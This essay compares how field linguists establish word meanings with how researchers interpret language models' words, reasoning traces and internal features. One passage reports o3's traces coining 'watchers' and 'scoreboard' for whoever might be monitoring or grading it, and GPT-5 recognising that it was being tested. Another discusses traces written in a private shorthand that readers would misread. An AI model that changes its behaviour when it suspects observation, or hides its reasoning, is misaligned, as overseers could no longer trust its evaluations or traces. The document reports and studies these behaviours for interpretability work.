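# How field linguists establish word meanings, and how far their methods can show what a language model's words and internal features mean

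## What has to be found out: words, concepts and the inside of a language model

Field semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean in languages the linguist does not yet speak. Field linguists usually have no good dictionary to start from. They work with consultants, speakers of the language who answer questions about it, and infer meanings from what the consultants call things and which sentences they accept. Researchers who study language models, the programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, face a similar problem. A model writes ordinary English, and researchers label the patterns of activity inside it with ordinary English words. In both cases, someone has to check whether a word means what a reader would assume it means.

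The word *kangaroo* is an old example of how such a check can go wrong. James Cook's crew wrote it down in 1770 at the Endeavour River, in what is now north-east Queensland. It came from the local language, Guugu Yimithirr. *Guugu Yimithirr* (Haviland 2006) defines it as "large grey wallaroo", a single kind of animal. The British then took the word far south to Sydney, where people spoke a different language. Watkin Tench, a marine officer there, found that the local people called every animal he showed them *kangaroo*, except dogs. In the passage that the State Library of NSW reprints in its dictionary entry *animal*, Tench describes a group of them looking at penned sheep and repeatedly shouting the word. He concluded that the country must have very few kinds of wild animal.

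In a later account, published in 1793 and quoted by the etymology site Wordorigins in *kangaroo* (2021), Tench reported that the local name for the large grey animal was *patagaran*, and that nobody in Sydney had used *kangaroo* for any animal until the British introduced it. A man named Colbee, looking at some newly landed cows, asked Tench whether they were kangaroos. The Sydney people had apparently taken *kangaroo* for the newcomers' word for a large animal. Both sides would have applied the word to every kangaroo they saw, so the difference in meaning showed only with other animals, such as sheep and cows. Even then, Tench at first attributed the Sydney people's usage to the local fauna.

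With a language model, the surprise tends to be a familiar word used in an unfamiliar way. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied the text that the company's o3 model wrote for itself while working on problems, at successive stages of training. Words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but became more frequent, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the situation in the task. A single use of "scoreboard" in a task about a game would not have stood out, and the researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot these words. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but credited the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya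 comment that this may not have been a mistake about the source, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

### Same cases, different meanings

The extension of a word is the set of things or situations to which it applies. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) gives an example of two phrases that could have the same extension but different meanings, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". They would have the same extension if every creature with one of these organs also had the other.

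The concepts differ. For testing, a concept is a way of sorting things and the conclusions that people draw from the sorting. Someone who learns that an animal has a heart expects it to have a pulse, while someone who learns that it has a kidney expects it to produce urine.

So two words can agree on every case seen so far for different reasons. With *kangaroo*, the extensions differed, but the early sample happened to miss the difference, and looking at more animals revealed it. With hearts and kidneys, looking at more animals may never help. The linguist has to describe an imaginary creature with a heart and no kidney and ask which phrase fits it, or ask what follows from each phrase. In both examples, the evidence so far underdetermines the meaning. It fits several hypotheses, though further evidence could decide between them. Quine later argued for the much stronger claim that several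 translations would fit even all possible evidence.

### What there is to look at in a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. Tokens do not match dictionary words one to one. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists "Primary", "PRIMARY" and "primary" with a space before it as separate tokens of Google's Gemma 2 model.

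For every token it reads, the model computes a list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers are its internal activity. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each. A single number rarely has a meaning anybody could name, because it takes part in many unrelated concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in this 4,096-dimensional space (in effect, fixed mixtures of the numbers) that they treat as standing for something, such as "this text is in Chinese".

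A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds candidate features without any instruction about what to look for. It turns the model's list of numbers *x* into a much longer list *a*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*a* = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*ᵈᵉᶜ *a* + *b*ᵈᵉᶜ

Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s until the rebuilt list *x̂* is close to *x*. The step σ sets most entries of *a* to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of the second matrix is the direction of one feature. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) re-describes the 4,096 numbers with about 65,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Like a gloss that a linguist writes down on the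 first day of fieldwork, this description is provisional.

A probe, by contrast, starts with a property the researcher already has in mind. It is a simple classifier trained to detect that property from the numbers that make up a network's internal activity, often just by taking a weighted sum of them and applying a cut-off. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes that could tell from the network's activity alone whether there was a black tile on the square e4.

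In an intervention, researchers change a network's activity and observe how its behaviour changes. When Li and colleagues changed the pattern for a black tile on e4 into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually use the formula *h′* = *h* + α*d*, where *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, *d* is a feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. In one example from the Qwen team, a model prompted in English mixed Chinese into its answer. The team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared.

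Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for the sixth Catalan number (part of a sequence that comes up in counting problems) might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 in its trace and then answer 42.

### Answers, traces and features

Somebody might therefore want to decode three things: the words a model writes to people, the words in its reasoning trace, and its internal features. Findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

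Studying the words a model writes to people is the closest to ordinary fieldwork. A human community already uses those words, so researchers have a standard to compare the model's usage with. They can also ask the model about as many sentences as they like.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that words in a model's trace may not mean what they mean in its answer, even though both consist of the same tokens and come out of the same machinery. Training shapes the answer for human readers, but where it rewards only the final answer, the trace can contain anything that helps to reach it. They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. Such a person would write down whatever was useful for the next ten seconds, quite possibly in a private shorthand. In their own example, a program computes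 Catalan numbers but adds ten to each number it writes in its trace and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. The program's answer is still 42, but its trace runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who takes the trace at face value is wrong about every number in it.

That example is invented, so it shows only that a trace *could* work this way. Levy and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that training on so much human text inclines a model to use words consistently with their ordinary meanings, and they leave the question open. o3's use of "watchers" and "scoreboard" is a real but milder case, because the new uses are still related to the old ones and a person can guess them once she knows to look.

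Features are stranger than words, because no community uses them and no one wrote them to be read. The researcher chooses the English word that labels a feature. A linguist can ask a consultant, "Would you still call it that if it had no tail?" A researcher studying a feature can only run more text through the model and see when the feature becomes active, or change the feature and see what the model does.

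### Information and use

Those two procedures correspond to two old ideas about what gives a mental state its content, which Chalmers calls information and use. On an information principle, a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, meaning that it correlates with them under the relevant conditions. On a use principle, a state represents cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. The first principle concerns what makes the state active, and the second concerns what the state brings about. Probes and lists of activating passages therefore provide evidence of information, while interventions provide evidence of use.

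*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats a standard warning that a probe can score well merely by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give the words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels just as easily, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model represents.

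A probe can also find real information that a model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read from the models' activity how deep the nesting went, a measure of distance within it, and which bracket was the most recent one still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, but blocking access to the most recent open bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Some middle-layer states influenced the count although a probe could barely read it there, while final-layer states from which a probe read the count well had no influence on the answer.

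Arad and colleagues measured separately what activates a feature in a language model and what the feature makes the model write. They used each feature's direction to calculate the twenty tokens it most promotes. For the input score, they took the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and calculated what share of them are on that list. The output score measures how much more likely the promoted tokens become when researchers amplify the feature after a neutral opening. One feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate amplification did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl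 with messy hair. The word "hair" does not activate this feature, but other words may, such as those that tend to come before "hair". Most of the several thousand features they sampled had one high score and one near zero.

This matters for the common practice of naming features by what activates them, and also for probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe for whether a statement is true. The features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen partly by their activity. The gap between what a probe can detect and what affects behaviour seems to depend on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probing recovered a concept's broader category in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B changing the relevant directions only weakly affected the words predicted.

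Use alone works better than correlation for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, where it is hard to say what the state should correlate with. But Chalmers notes that use often leaves several possible meanings, and he gives an edit to the model GPT-J as an example. Meng and colleagues found the activity in GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the model so that it wrote "Rome". The edited model's output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a changed belief. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower. The edit may have changed the model's belief about where the tower is, or it may have changed what tends to follow the words "Eiffel Tower", and the flight advice fits both.

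The best cases have both kinds of evidence. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model keep talking about the bridge. But other bridges can also activate it. The feature may be wrong about those bridges, or it may stand for something broader than its label. The same question arises with Tench's sheep. The philosopher Harding's criteria, summarised in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), require information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, meaning that the activity must in principle be able to get the property wrong. The last requirement is reasonable, but it does not help to choose a label, since nobody can call the other bridges errors before deciding what the feature stands for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this requirement and also objects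 that Harding's criteria tie representation to one task at a time. That objection has some force for word meanings, because a person who has a concept can use it in tasks that no tester thought of.

### How closely a word tracks a concept

Tracking a concept means using a word where a person with the concept would use it, not using it where they wouldn't, and drawing the same consequences from it. Tests vary considerably in how much of this they cover, so it helps to separate four grades. The examples use *kangaroo* in its present English sense.

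| Grade of tracking | What has to agree with human use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Applying the word to typical instances | A grey kangaroo in a field |
| Near misses | Withholding it from things that differ in a respect that matters | A wallaby |
| Unusual cases | Judging odd or imaginary instances as people do | A kangaroo born without a tail; a mechanical one |
| Consequences | Concluding from the word what people conclude | It is a marsupial, and a female may have young in her pouch |

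The Sydney use of *kangaroo* matched the British use on ordinary cases but differed on animals much less like a kangaroo than a wallaby is. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same real animals, so that even carefully chosen near misses can't distinguish them, and only imaginary animals and the consequences of each description can. The Golden Gate feature does well on ordinary cases but less well on near misses. After researchers edited GPT-J to relocate the Eiffel Tower, the model's outputs reflected some consequences of the move but not others.

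The first three grades mostly test information, and consequences test use. Passing a later grade does not always mean passing the earlier ones. Someone who has only read about wallaroos may draw every correct conclusion about them yet fail to recognise one across a paddock, and a model that has learned mainly from text could easily have the same gap. People also disagree about unusual cases, so a fair test of those cases compares the model with the spread of human answers instead of assuming a single right one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* uses related criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), but it applies them to whole beliefs, to judge whether a model represents a statement as true.

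The conclusions o3 draws from a word like "scoreboard" in its trace are probably the most telling evidence of what it means by the word. An English speaker who reads that there is a scoreboard concludes that somebody is keeping score in a game. If a model writes the word and then proceeds as though someone were checking its work, it has drawn a different conclusion, even if every earlier use of the word referred to a real scoreboard.

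## Testing sentences in controlled situations

A linguist can find out whether *kangaroo* covers sheep by pointing at a sheep and asking a speaker. Pointing does not work for words like *again* and *if*, or for the difference between *believe* and *suspect*. Field linguists therefore test whole sentences. They describe a situation and ask a speaker whether they could use a particular sentence in it. This is a form of elicitation, which means asking speakers for language data rather than recording what they happen to say.

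### The elicitation cycle

The work usually begins with translation. Using a language they share, called the contact language, the linguist asks the consultant how to say things in the language under study. The answers suggest a hypothesis about what a word means. The linguist then constructs situations in which speakers should accept a sentence if the hypothesis is right, and others in which they should reject it. If a judgment contradicts the prediction, the linguist has to revise the hypothesis.

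*Semantic elicitation in the field* (Pasquereau 2022) gives an example from Seri, a language of Mexico with about 900 speakers. Seri verbs have a special form for repeated action. To test whether this form of "write" has to mean writing several things, Pasquereau built the sentence "Maria wrote a letter" with the verb in this form. Three of the first five consultants rejected the sentence, and one explained that the form was only for several letters. When Pasquereau put it to a group of speakers, one of them thought of a situation that fitted, in which Maria wrote a very long letter in several sittings. A speaker who had firmly rejected the sentence then accepted it. So the form requires writing on several occasions, but it can be the same letter each time.

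The same form of the verb "stand" can be used for trees only if a person can tell them apart. Pasquereau asked consultants to imagine looking down from a mountain on unbroken forest, and they said that "There are trees" with this form would be a lie. They called the same sentence true when three rivers divided the forest. The English translation is the same in both cases, and only the consultants' rejection of the first revealed the difference. These first judgments were informal, so Pasquereau put the pair into a questionnaire for more speakers.

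For each hypothesis, Pasquereau prepares about five situations that should get one answer and five that should get the other. A session mixes situations for several hypotheses in random order, so that speakers are less likely to guess what is being tested. Speakers choose between "true", "a lie" and "not a lie but could be more specific", and they practise first on easy cases, such as someone saying "I'm cold" in the July heat.

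### What an answer is evidence of

AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, describe the basic judgment task. The researcher presents a speaker with a sentence known to be grammatical and a context, meaning the presumed facts of the world and of the conversation. The speaker judges whether the sentence is true in that context, or whether it is felicitous, meaning appropriate to the situation. A sentence can be true but infelicitous, as an example from Matthewson (2022), in *Semantic fieldwork*, shows. A woman with three children is asked how many she has and replies, "I have two." Her reply is true, strictly speaking, because anyone who has three children has two, but it is not an appropriate answer to the question.

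An earlier article by Matthewson, *On the Methodology of Semantic Fieldwork* (2004), shaped much of current practice. It calls a translation "a clue rather than a result" and accepts only judgments in particular contexts as real evidence about when a sentence is true. A hypothesis about meaning predicts the situations in which a sentence is true, so a consultant's judgment in a particular situation tests the hypothesis. A translation only supplies another sentence, and the linguist may not know exactly how the consultant understands that one either.

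*A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation* (Bohnemeyer 2011) describes a Yucatec Maya compound verb, made up of "extinguish" and "blow", that looks as if it means "blow out". But speakers see no contradiction in saying that someone "extinguish-blew" the candle and it didn't go out. The verb must mean something like "blow at a flame as if to extinguish it". "Blow out" would have been a reasonable translation in most real situations, because candles usually do go out. *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) found that words for properties in the West Chadic languages are verbs of becoming, and that their translations had obscured this during the analysis.

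A speaker's acceptance of a sentence is stronger evidence about its truth than a rejection. Erlewine and Kotek (2014), in *Language reports*, summarise Matthewson's two principles: if a speaker accepts a sentence in a context, it is true there, and if it is false there, speakers will reject it. But speakers may also reject a sentence because it is ungrammatical, odd or contrary to local custom. Matthewson reports that a Hausa speaker rejected a perfectly good sentence meaning "Audu is cooking beans" on the grounds that Audu is a man's name and men don't cook. Erlewine and Kotek pass on a useful follow-up question: does it sound as if I am lying or mistaken about the facts, or just saying something funny?

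Bohnemeyer goes further, arguing that a response becomes data only once the researcher knows how the speaker understood the task and the materials, and what the speaker meant by the answer. Without this knowledge, the researcher can misinterpret the response. In one Yucatec test, Pedro is singing when somebody interrupts him and he stops. An English speaker would probably say that Pedro has sung, but most consultants said he hadn't. They normally take the verb to mean singing a song, and Pedro hadn't finished his.

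### The Koryak verb *ivək*

Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka Peninsula in the Russian Far East, has several hundred speakers left. Its verb *ivək* has no single-word equivalent in Russian or English. In *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork*, Abramovitz and Močnik (2023) describe how they investigated the verb with eight women aged 50 to 85, using Russian as the contact language.

"Melljo *ivək* it is raining" can mean that Melljo says, thinks, hopes or fears that it is raining, or allows that it might be. It can't mean that Melljo knows or imagines it. If the verb for raining carries a marker of unreality, the sentence means that Melljo wishes it would rain. *Ivək* can also mean telling someone to do something when an infinitive or a command follows it.

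Translation revealed some of these readings and hid others. When consultants translated *ivək* into Russian, they nearly always chose "say" and occasionally "think". When one consultant translated "I hope it will rain" into Koryak, she used a different verb that specifically means "hope". This left open whether *ivək* could also be used there, and later tests showed that it could. Another consultant accepted a sentence with *ivək* as something a person in doubt about God might say, then translated it into Russian as thinking that God exists and thinking that he doesn't. Just before this, she had rejected "It's not raining, but Hewngyto knows that it's raining" and agreed that it was a contradiction, so she was not unusually tolerant of contradictions. Abramovitz and Močnik suspect that their consultants use the Russian verbs for saying and thinking as flexibly as *ivək*. If so, a linguist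 who trusted the translation would have misunderstood both the Russian and the Koryak.

Plain judgments ran into a different problem. In one story, an acquaintance asks Hewngyto whether his wife is at home making jam. He answers that he doesn't know, and that he *ivək* she is. Someone else then asks whether she is in the forest picking berries, and he gives the same answer. He contradicts himself if *ivək* means "think", but not if it means "allow for the possibility". The consultant rejected the story. Linguists normally assume that when a situation rules out one reading of a word, speakers will turn to another if the word has one, so her rejection would have counted against the reading "allow for the possibility".

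The matching task is meant for such cases. The linguist presents a situation, a Koryak sentence, and a Russian sentence that spells out one possible reading, then asks whether the Koryak sentence can express the same thought as the Russian one in that situation. When Abramovitz and Močnik put Hewngyto's two replies into Russian with the verb *dopuskat'* ("to allow that something may be so"), the consultant readily confirmed the match and added that the story was fine on that reading. Asking about the "same thought" produced consistent answers, while asking about the "same meaning" tended to produce word-for-word translations.

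The task may lead the speaker to accept a reading simply by suggesting it to her. Abramovitz and Močnik reply that consultants consistently refused certain readings, which people who were merely being agreeable wouldn't do. This is a good reply, but the task could still make speakers somewhat more likely to say yes. The linguist Roger Schwarzschild suggested measuring this effect by running matching tasks on a well-studied language and comparing the results with ordinary judgments.

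A contradiction test also supports the weak reading. In English, "it might be raining and it might not be raining" is fine, but the same sentence with "must" is contradictory. Abramovitz and Močnik tested the Koryak version of "Hewngyto *ivək* it is raining, but he also *ivək* it is not raining", and speakers accepted it. They rejected it when *ləmalavək*, "believe", replaced *ivək*. Only the verb differs, so neither the rest of the sentence nor the weather can explain the rejection.

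Acceptance of the sentence doesn't establish the weak reading by itself, because *ivək* can mean "say" as well as "think", and a liar can say that it is raining while thinking that it isn't. Matching the sentence with *dopuskat'* rules out this explanation, because it fixes the weak reading in both halves.

Abramovitz and Močnik's analysis treats the two strengths as two ways of using one set. Let *M* be the set of all situations compatible with what Hewngyto believes or, on the "say" reading, with what he has said. For a statement *p*:

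- strong reading: *p* is true in every situation in *M*
- weak reading: *p* is true in every situation in some non-empty part of *M*

If he has no idea about the weather, *M* contains both rainy and dry situations. On the weak reading, "he *ivək* it is raining" and "he *ivək* it is not raining" are then both true, the first because of the rainy situations and the second because of the dry ones. On the strong reading, both sentences could be true only if every situation in *M* were both rainy and dry.

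In this analysis, the verb itself covers only saying and thinking, while hoping and fearing come from unpronounced material elsewhere in the sentence. The judgments show that the whole sentence can express a hope, but deciding which part of it contributes the hoping requires a theory of grammar.

Abramovitz and Močnik drew a comic strip about a teacher who thinks that his students are doing badly but tells the principal that they are doing well. The consultants couldn't follow it. After leaving Kamchatka, the linguists concluded that the consultants had probably mistaken the thought bubbles for speech.

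### Texts, questions or experiments

Some linguists think nobody should collect data this way. Alexandra Aikhenvald, in the 2018 introduction to a handbook on evidentials (markers of how a speaker knows something, such as from hearsay), argues that elicitation produces artificial sentences and tempts linguists to impose English categories. She endorses R. M. W. Dixon's view that grammatical elicitation "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork", and thinks linguists should work from stories and conversations instead.

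Matthewson replies that a hypothesis that starts from English is harmless if the linguist tests it and drops it when it fails, and that translations make up only a small part of the evidence. She also points out that English speakers find it easy to judge such sentences. If a baby smiles for the first time a minute after birth and his father says "He smiled again!", English speakers can tell that the sentence is odd. There is no reason to think that speakers of other languages lack this ability.

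Matthewson's strongest argument is that texts can't reliably show which sentences speakers would reject. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether an evidential can attach to a noun phrase. In elicitation, the linguist builds such a sentence, finds a suitable context and asks a speaker about it. An example in a collection of texts would show that the evidential can attach this way, but the absence of examples might be an accident, and for a small language nobody will ever have enough text to exclude that. Matthewson compares relying on texts alone to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall. The Koryak case supports her argument. Abramovitz and Močnik suspect that people express partial belief less often than full belief, so the weak reading of *ivək* would be scarce in stories, and no story would contain the rejected sentence with "believe". Aikhenvald is right about the dangers of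 translation, however, as the consultant's Russian sentence about God shows.

Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko (2013) make the opposite complaint, that linguists' data are too thin to test hypotheses properly. They want many participants who don't know the hypothesis, and many different test sentences, mixed with distractors and presented in an order that varies from person to person. They make an exception for languages whose speakers are hard to reach, but consider conclusions from such data weaker and more speculative.

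Matthewson works on St'át'imcets and Gitksan in British Columbia, which had about 98 and 523 fluent speakers in 2018, so large samples are impossible. She quotes Judith Tonhauser's practice of collecting around five pieces of data from three to five speakers for each hypothesis, and typically reporting a hypothesis only if all the speakers agree throughout. Matthewson also thinks a single speaker's grammar is worth studying in its own right. Larger studies are not always better. Experiments on Akan, a West African language, produced results that conflicted with small-scale fieldwork, and the experimenters attributed this partly to inconsistent spelling and participants' unfamiliarity with the procedure.

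She does want fieldworkers to control contexts, repeat their tests and report how many speakers they asked. That seems right, but as she acknowledges, readers still have to trust the fieldworker not to have picked the convenient examples. Publishing only unanimous results makes each published claim more reliable, but it can also leave out the parts of a language on which speakers disagree.

### Judgment tasks for models

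Researchers noticed o3's odd use of "scoreboard" by reading what the model happened to write, which is the approach Aikhenvald recommends. Judgment tasks can also show which uses a model rejects. In these tasks, the researcher writes a context, supplies a sentence and records whether the model accepts the sentence, what rating it gives or which of two words it chooses.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) had 25 models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two options. Each item was a separate query, with the options in random order. In one group of 49 people, anyone who got a question wrong saw it a second time, which helps to tell a guess from a settled judgment. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compared 35 models with 2,046 people on whether they agreed with statements such as "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic"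 (89% of people did). The study used 4,407 statements, more than any fieldworker could get through with a few elderly consultants.

Asking speakers to choose a word and asking them to judge one are different tests. The Koryak speaker who used another verb for "hope" also had that reading of *ivək*, but a test of word choice alone would have missed it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) therefore tests models both as speakers, which must produce a suitable response, and as listeners, which must judge one.

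Most of what Gibson and Fedorenko ask for is easy to do with a model. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, repeated an experiment in which 34 Spanish–English bilinguals chose between *el* and *la* before an English noun, as in "Ya estamos en __ plane". GPT-4o-mini completed all the items in about 72 seconds, while a person took roughly 25 minutes. Each run started afresh, so no answer could influence a later run. With people, such influence is a problem. Abramovitz and Močnik's consultants, for example, found the weak reading of *ivək* more easily if they had come across *dopuskat'* earlier in the session.

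Thirty-four runs of one model, though, are closer to one consultant answering 34 times than to 34 bilinguals with different histories. Starting each run fresh also prevents the kind of reconsideration that led to the "Aaah" in Seri, unless the researcher includes the earlier discussion in the prompt.

Ferrazzo's results also show how easily a score can be misread. The experiment was about what bilinguals do when they mix languages, so the model should be judged by how closely it matches them. When the Spanish translation of the noun for a lifeless object was feminine and had a feminine ending, people chose *la* 55% of the time and the model chose it 88% of the time. Ferrazzo describes this as the model outperforming people, but the difference of 33 percentage points is an error by the model.

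*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* cites two earlier studies in which language models often went along with false presuppositions (things a sentence takes for granted) when they weren't explicitly told to check them. For example, the question "Why did the king of France resign?" presupposes that France had a king. The matching task raised the same worry, which is probably more serious for models. The answer format can also push models towards negative answers. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 210 statements about values and 213 news headlines, and they gave more negative judgments when they had to choose between two answers than when they answered on a scale.

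Researchers can address both problems by including situations that the sentence doesn't fit and keeping the format fixed. If a model accepts a sentence in 90% of the situations that fit it but also in 85% of those that don't, the 90% shows very little, because the model barely distinguishes between the two.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison with people. In it, 120 English speakers and four models received the same instructions and the same 90 sentences, such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit". The words "his wetsuit" take for granted that Jack has one. Participants were told to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and to rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack has a wetsuit. In some sentences the if-clause had nothing to do with owning the item, as in "If Sara likes coffee,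 she'll bring her wetsuit". Half of the design added a line of background, such as the person's home city. The table gives the models' results with that line.

| Model | Average rating, relevant condition | Average rating, irrelevant condition | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.00 | 5.73 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.07 | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.87 | 0.26 |
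| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 6.17 | not significant |

People gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant. The two small models did the same, while GPT-5 and Gemini did the opposite. GPT-5 gave a 6 to both Jack's wetsuit and Sara's. Azin and colleagues describe Qwen's ranking as very close to the human one, which overstates a correlation of 0.38. They take GPT-5's equal ratings as a sign that it relies on the word "his" or "her" rather than on whether the condition is relevant.

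The theory that the study starts from gives some support to GPT-5's answers. According to that theory, listeners take the possession as true when the condition is irrelevant to it. From "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", they conclude that John has a sister. They should likewise conclude that Sara has a wetsuit if an honest speaker mentions it after an irrelevant condition. The average ratings of GPT-5 and Gemini follow this pattern, but people's ratings don't, perhaps because few coffee drinkers own wetsuits and participants relied on that. The models may differ from people only in how far they trust the speaker, and still understand "her wetsuit" exactly as people do. To distinguish a difference in trust from a difference in meaning, a fieldworker would describe a Sara who owns no wetsuit and ask both people and models whether the sentence still sounds right.

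## Asking speakers, and models, what they mean

A judgment task tests what a word means without anyone having to explain it. Asking for an explanation looks quicker. Consultants often volunteer one, and a language model will define any word on request.

### Consultants' explanations as clues

People can tell whether a sentence in their language sounds right without knowing why, so fieldworkers write down speakers' explanations and form hypotheses from them, but don't adopt them as the analysis. In *Elicitation*, a handout for a field methods class, Erlewine (2016) tells students to listen, take notes and thank the speaker, but to treat the explanation as only a "clue". The handout also lists questions to avoid, such as "Are there masculine and feminine nouns?", because a speaker would have to analyse the language to answer them.

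In a standard example from semantics, most people define the English word *bachelor* as "an unmarried man", but few would call the Pope a bachelor, or a man who has lived with the same partner for twenty years. People use the word fairly consistently, but their own definition wrongly includes these men.

The Seri consultant's explanation that the repeated form of "write" was only for several letters failed in a similar way but was still useful. It pointed to repetition, and it made a definite prediction that one new situation could refute. Erlewine would not have asked a speaker to think of that situation, on the grounds that inventing situations is the linguist's job. This is a sensible general rule, but in the Seri case a speaker came up with the long letter.

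An explanation therefore deserves trust to the extent that it predicts judgments the speaker hasn't given yet. The same standard works for models, where an explanation should predict use in cases the explainer had not seen.

### Prompted judgments and measured probabilities

A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better, or calculate the probability the model assigns to each. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy warned that these two methods can give different results. They called the answers to such questions metalinguistic judgments, meaning judgments about language, and argued that these answers may not match what the model represents internally.

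He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared both methods with a third, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. One of their test pairs was "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". They checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. They also showed it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English. For the third method, they trained a probe to tell good sentences from bad ones using the model's activity at the last token. The probe gave the best results, followed by probabilities and then prompting. On syntax, the probe scored 97% and prompting 56.1%, while guessing would give about 50%.

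On at least some pairs, then, these models gave the good sentence the higher probability but chose the bad one when asked, so their answers were a poor guide to what they would write.

A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, as the experiments with nested brackets showed, so He and colleagues go too far in treating the probe as the best measure of what a model knows. The comparison between prompting and probabilities is fairer, although probabilities also depend on how common the words are, so researchers compare near-identical sentences.

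Chat training considerably narrowed the gap between prompting and the probe for grammar, but made less difference for meaning, where the models had to decide, for example, whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks. These models are small and old by now, so the 56.1% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Prompting and the probe are still both worth measuring, because a model can learn how people talk about grammar separately from learning the grammar.

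### Teaching a model a new word

A model may define an ordinary word well because its training text included dictionaries, so a new word that nobody has defined makes a fairer test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, created such words for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. For each word, they added a token to the model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and then an answer that showed one behaviour, such as being a single sentence long. None of the examples described the behaviour. Unlike the odd words in o3's reasoning trace, these words have a known meaning, because the researchers chose it.

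They then put twelve questions to Gemma about each word, such as what kind of responses it stands for. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. To test this definition, the researchers put it in place of the new word and measured Gemma's behaviour on questions outside the training set. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap that the definition closes between Gemma's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples:

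score = (measured − normal) / (examples − normal)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A definition that brought the average down to 15.8 would score (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%. The researchers also tested single words that Gemma had given as synonyms.

| Behaviour taught | New word | Gemma's definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
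| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the definitions pass. They reproduced nearly all of the word's effect on new questions, so they did predict use.

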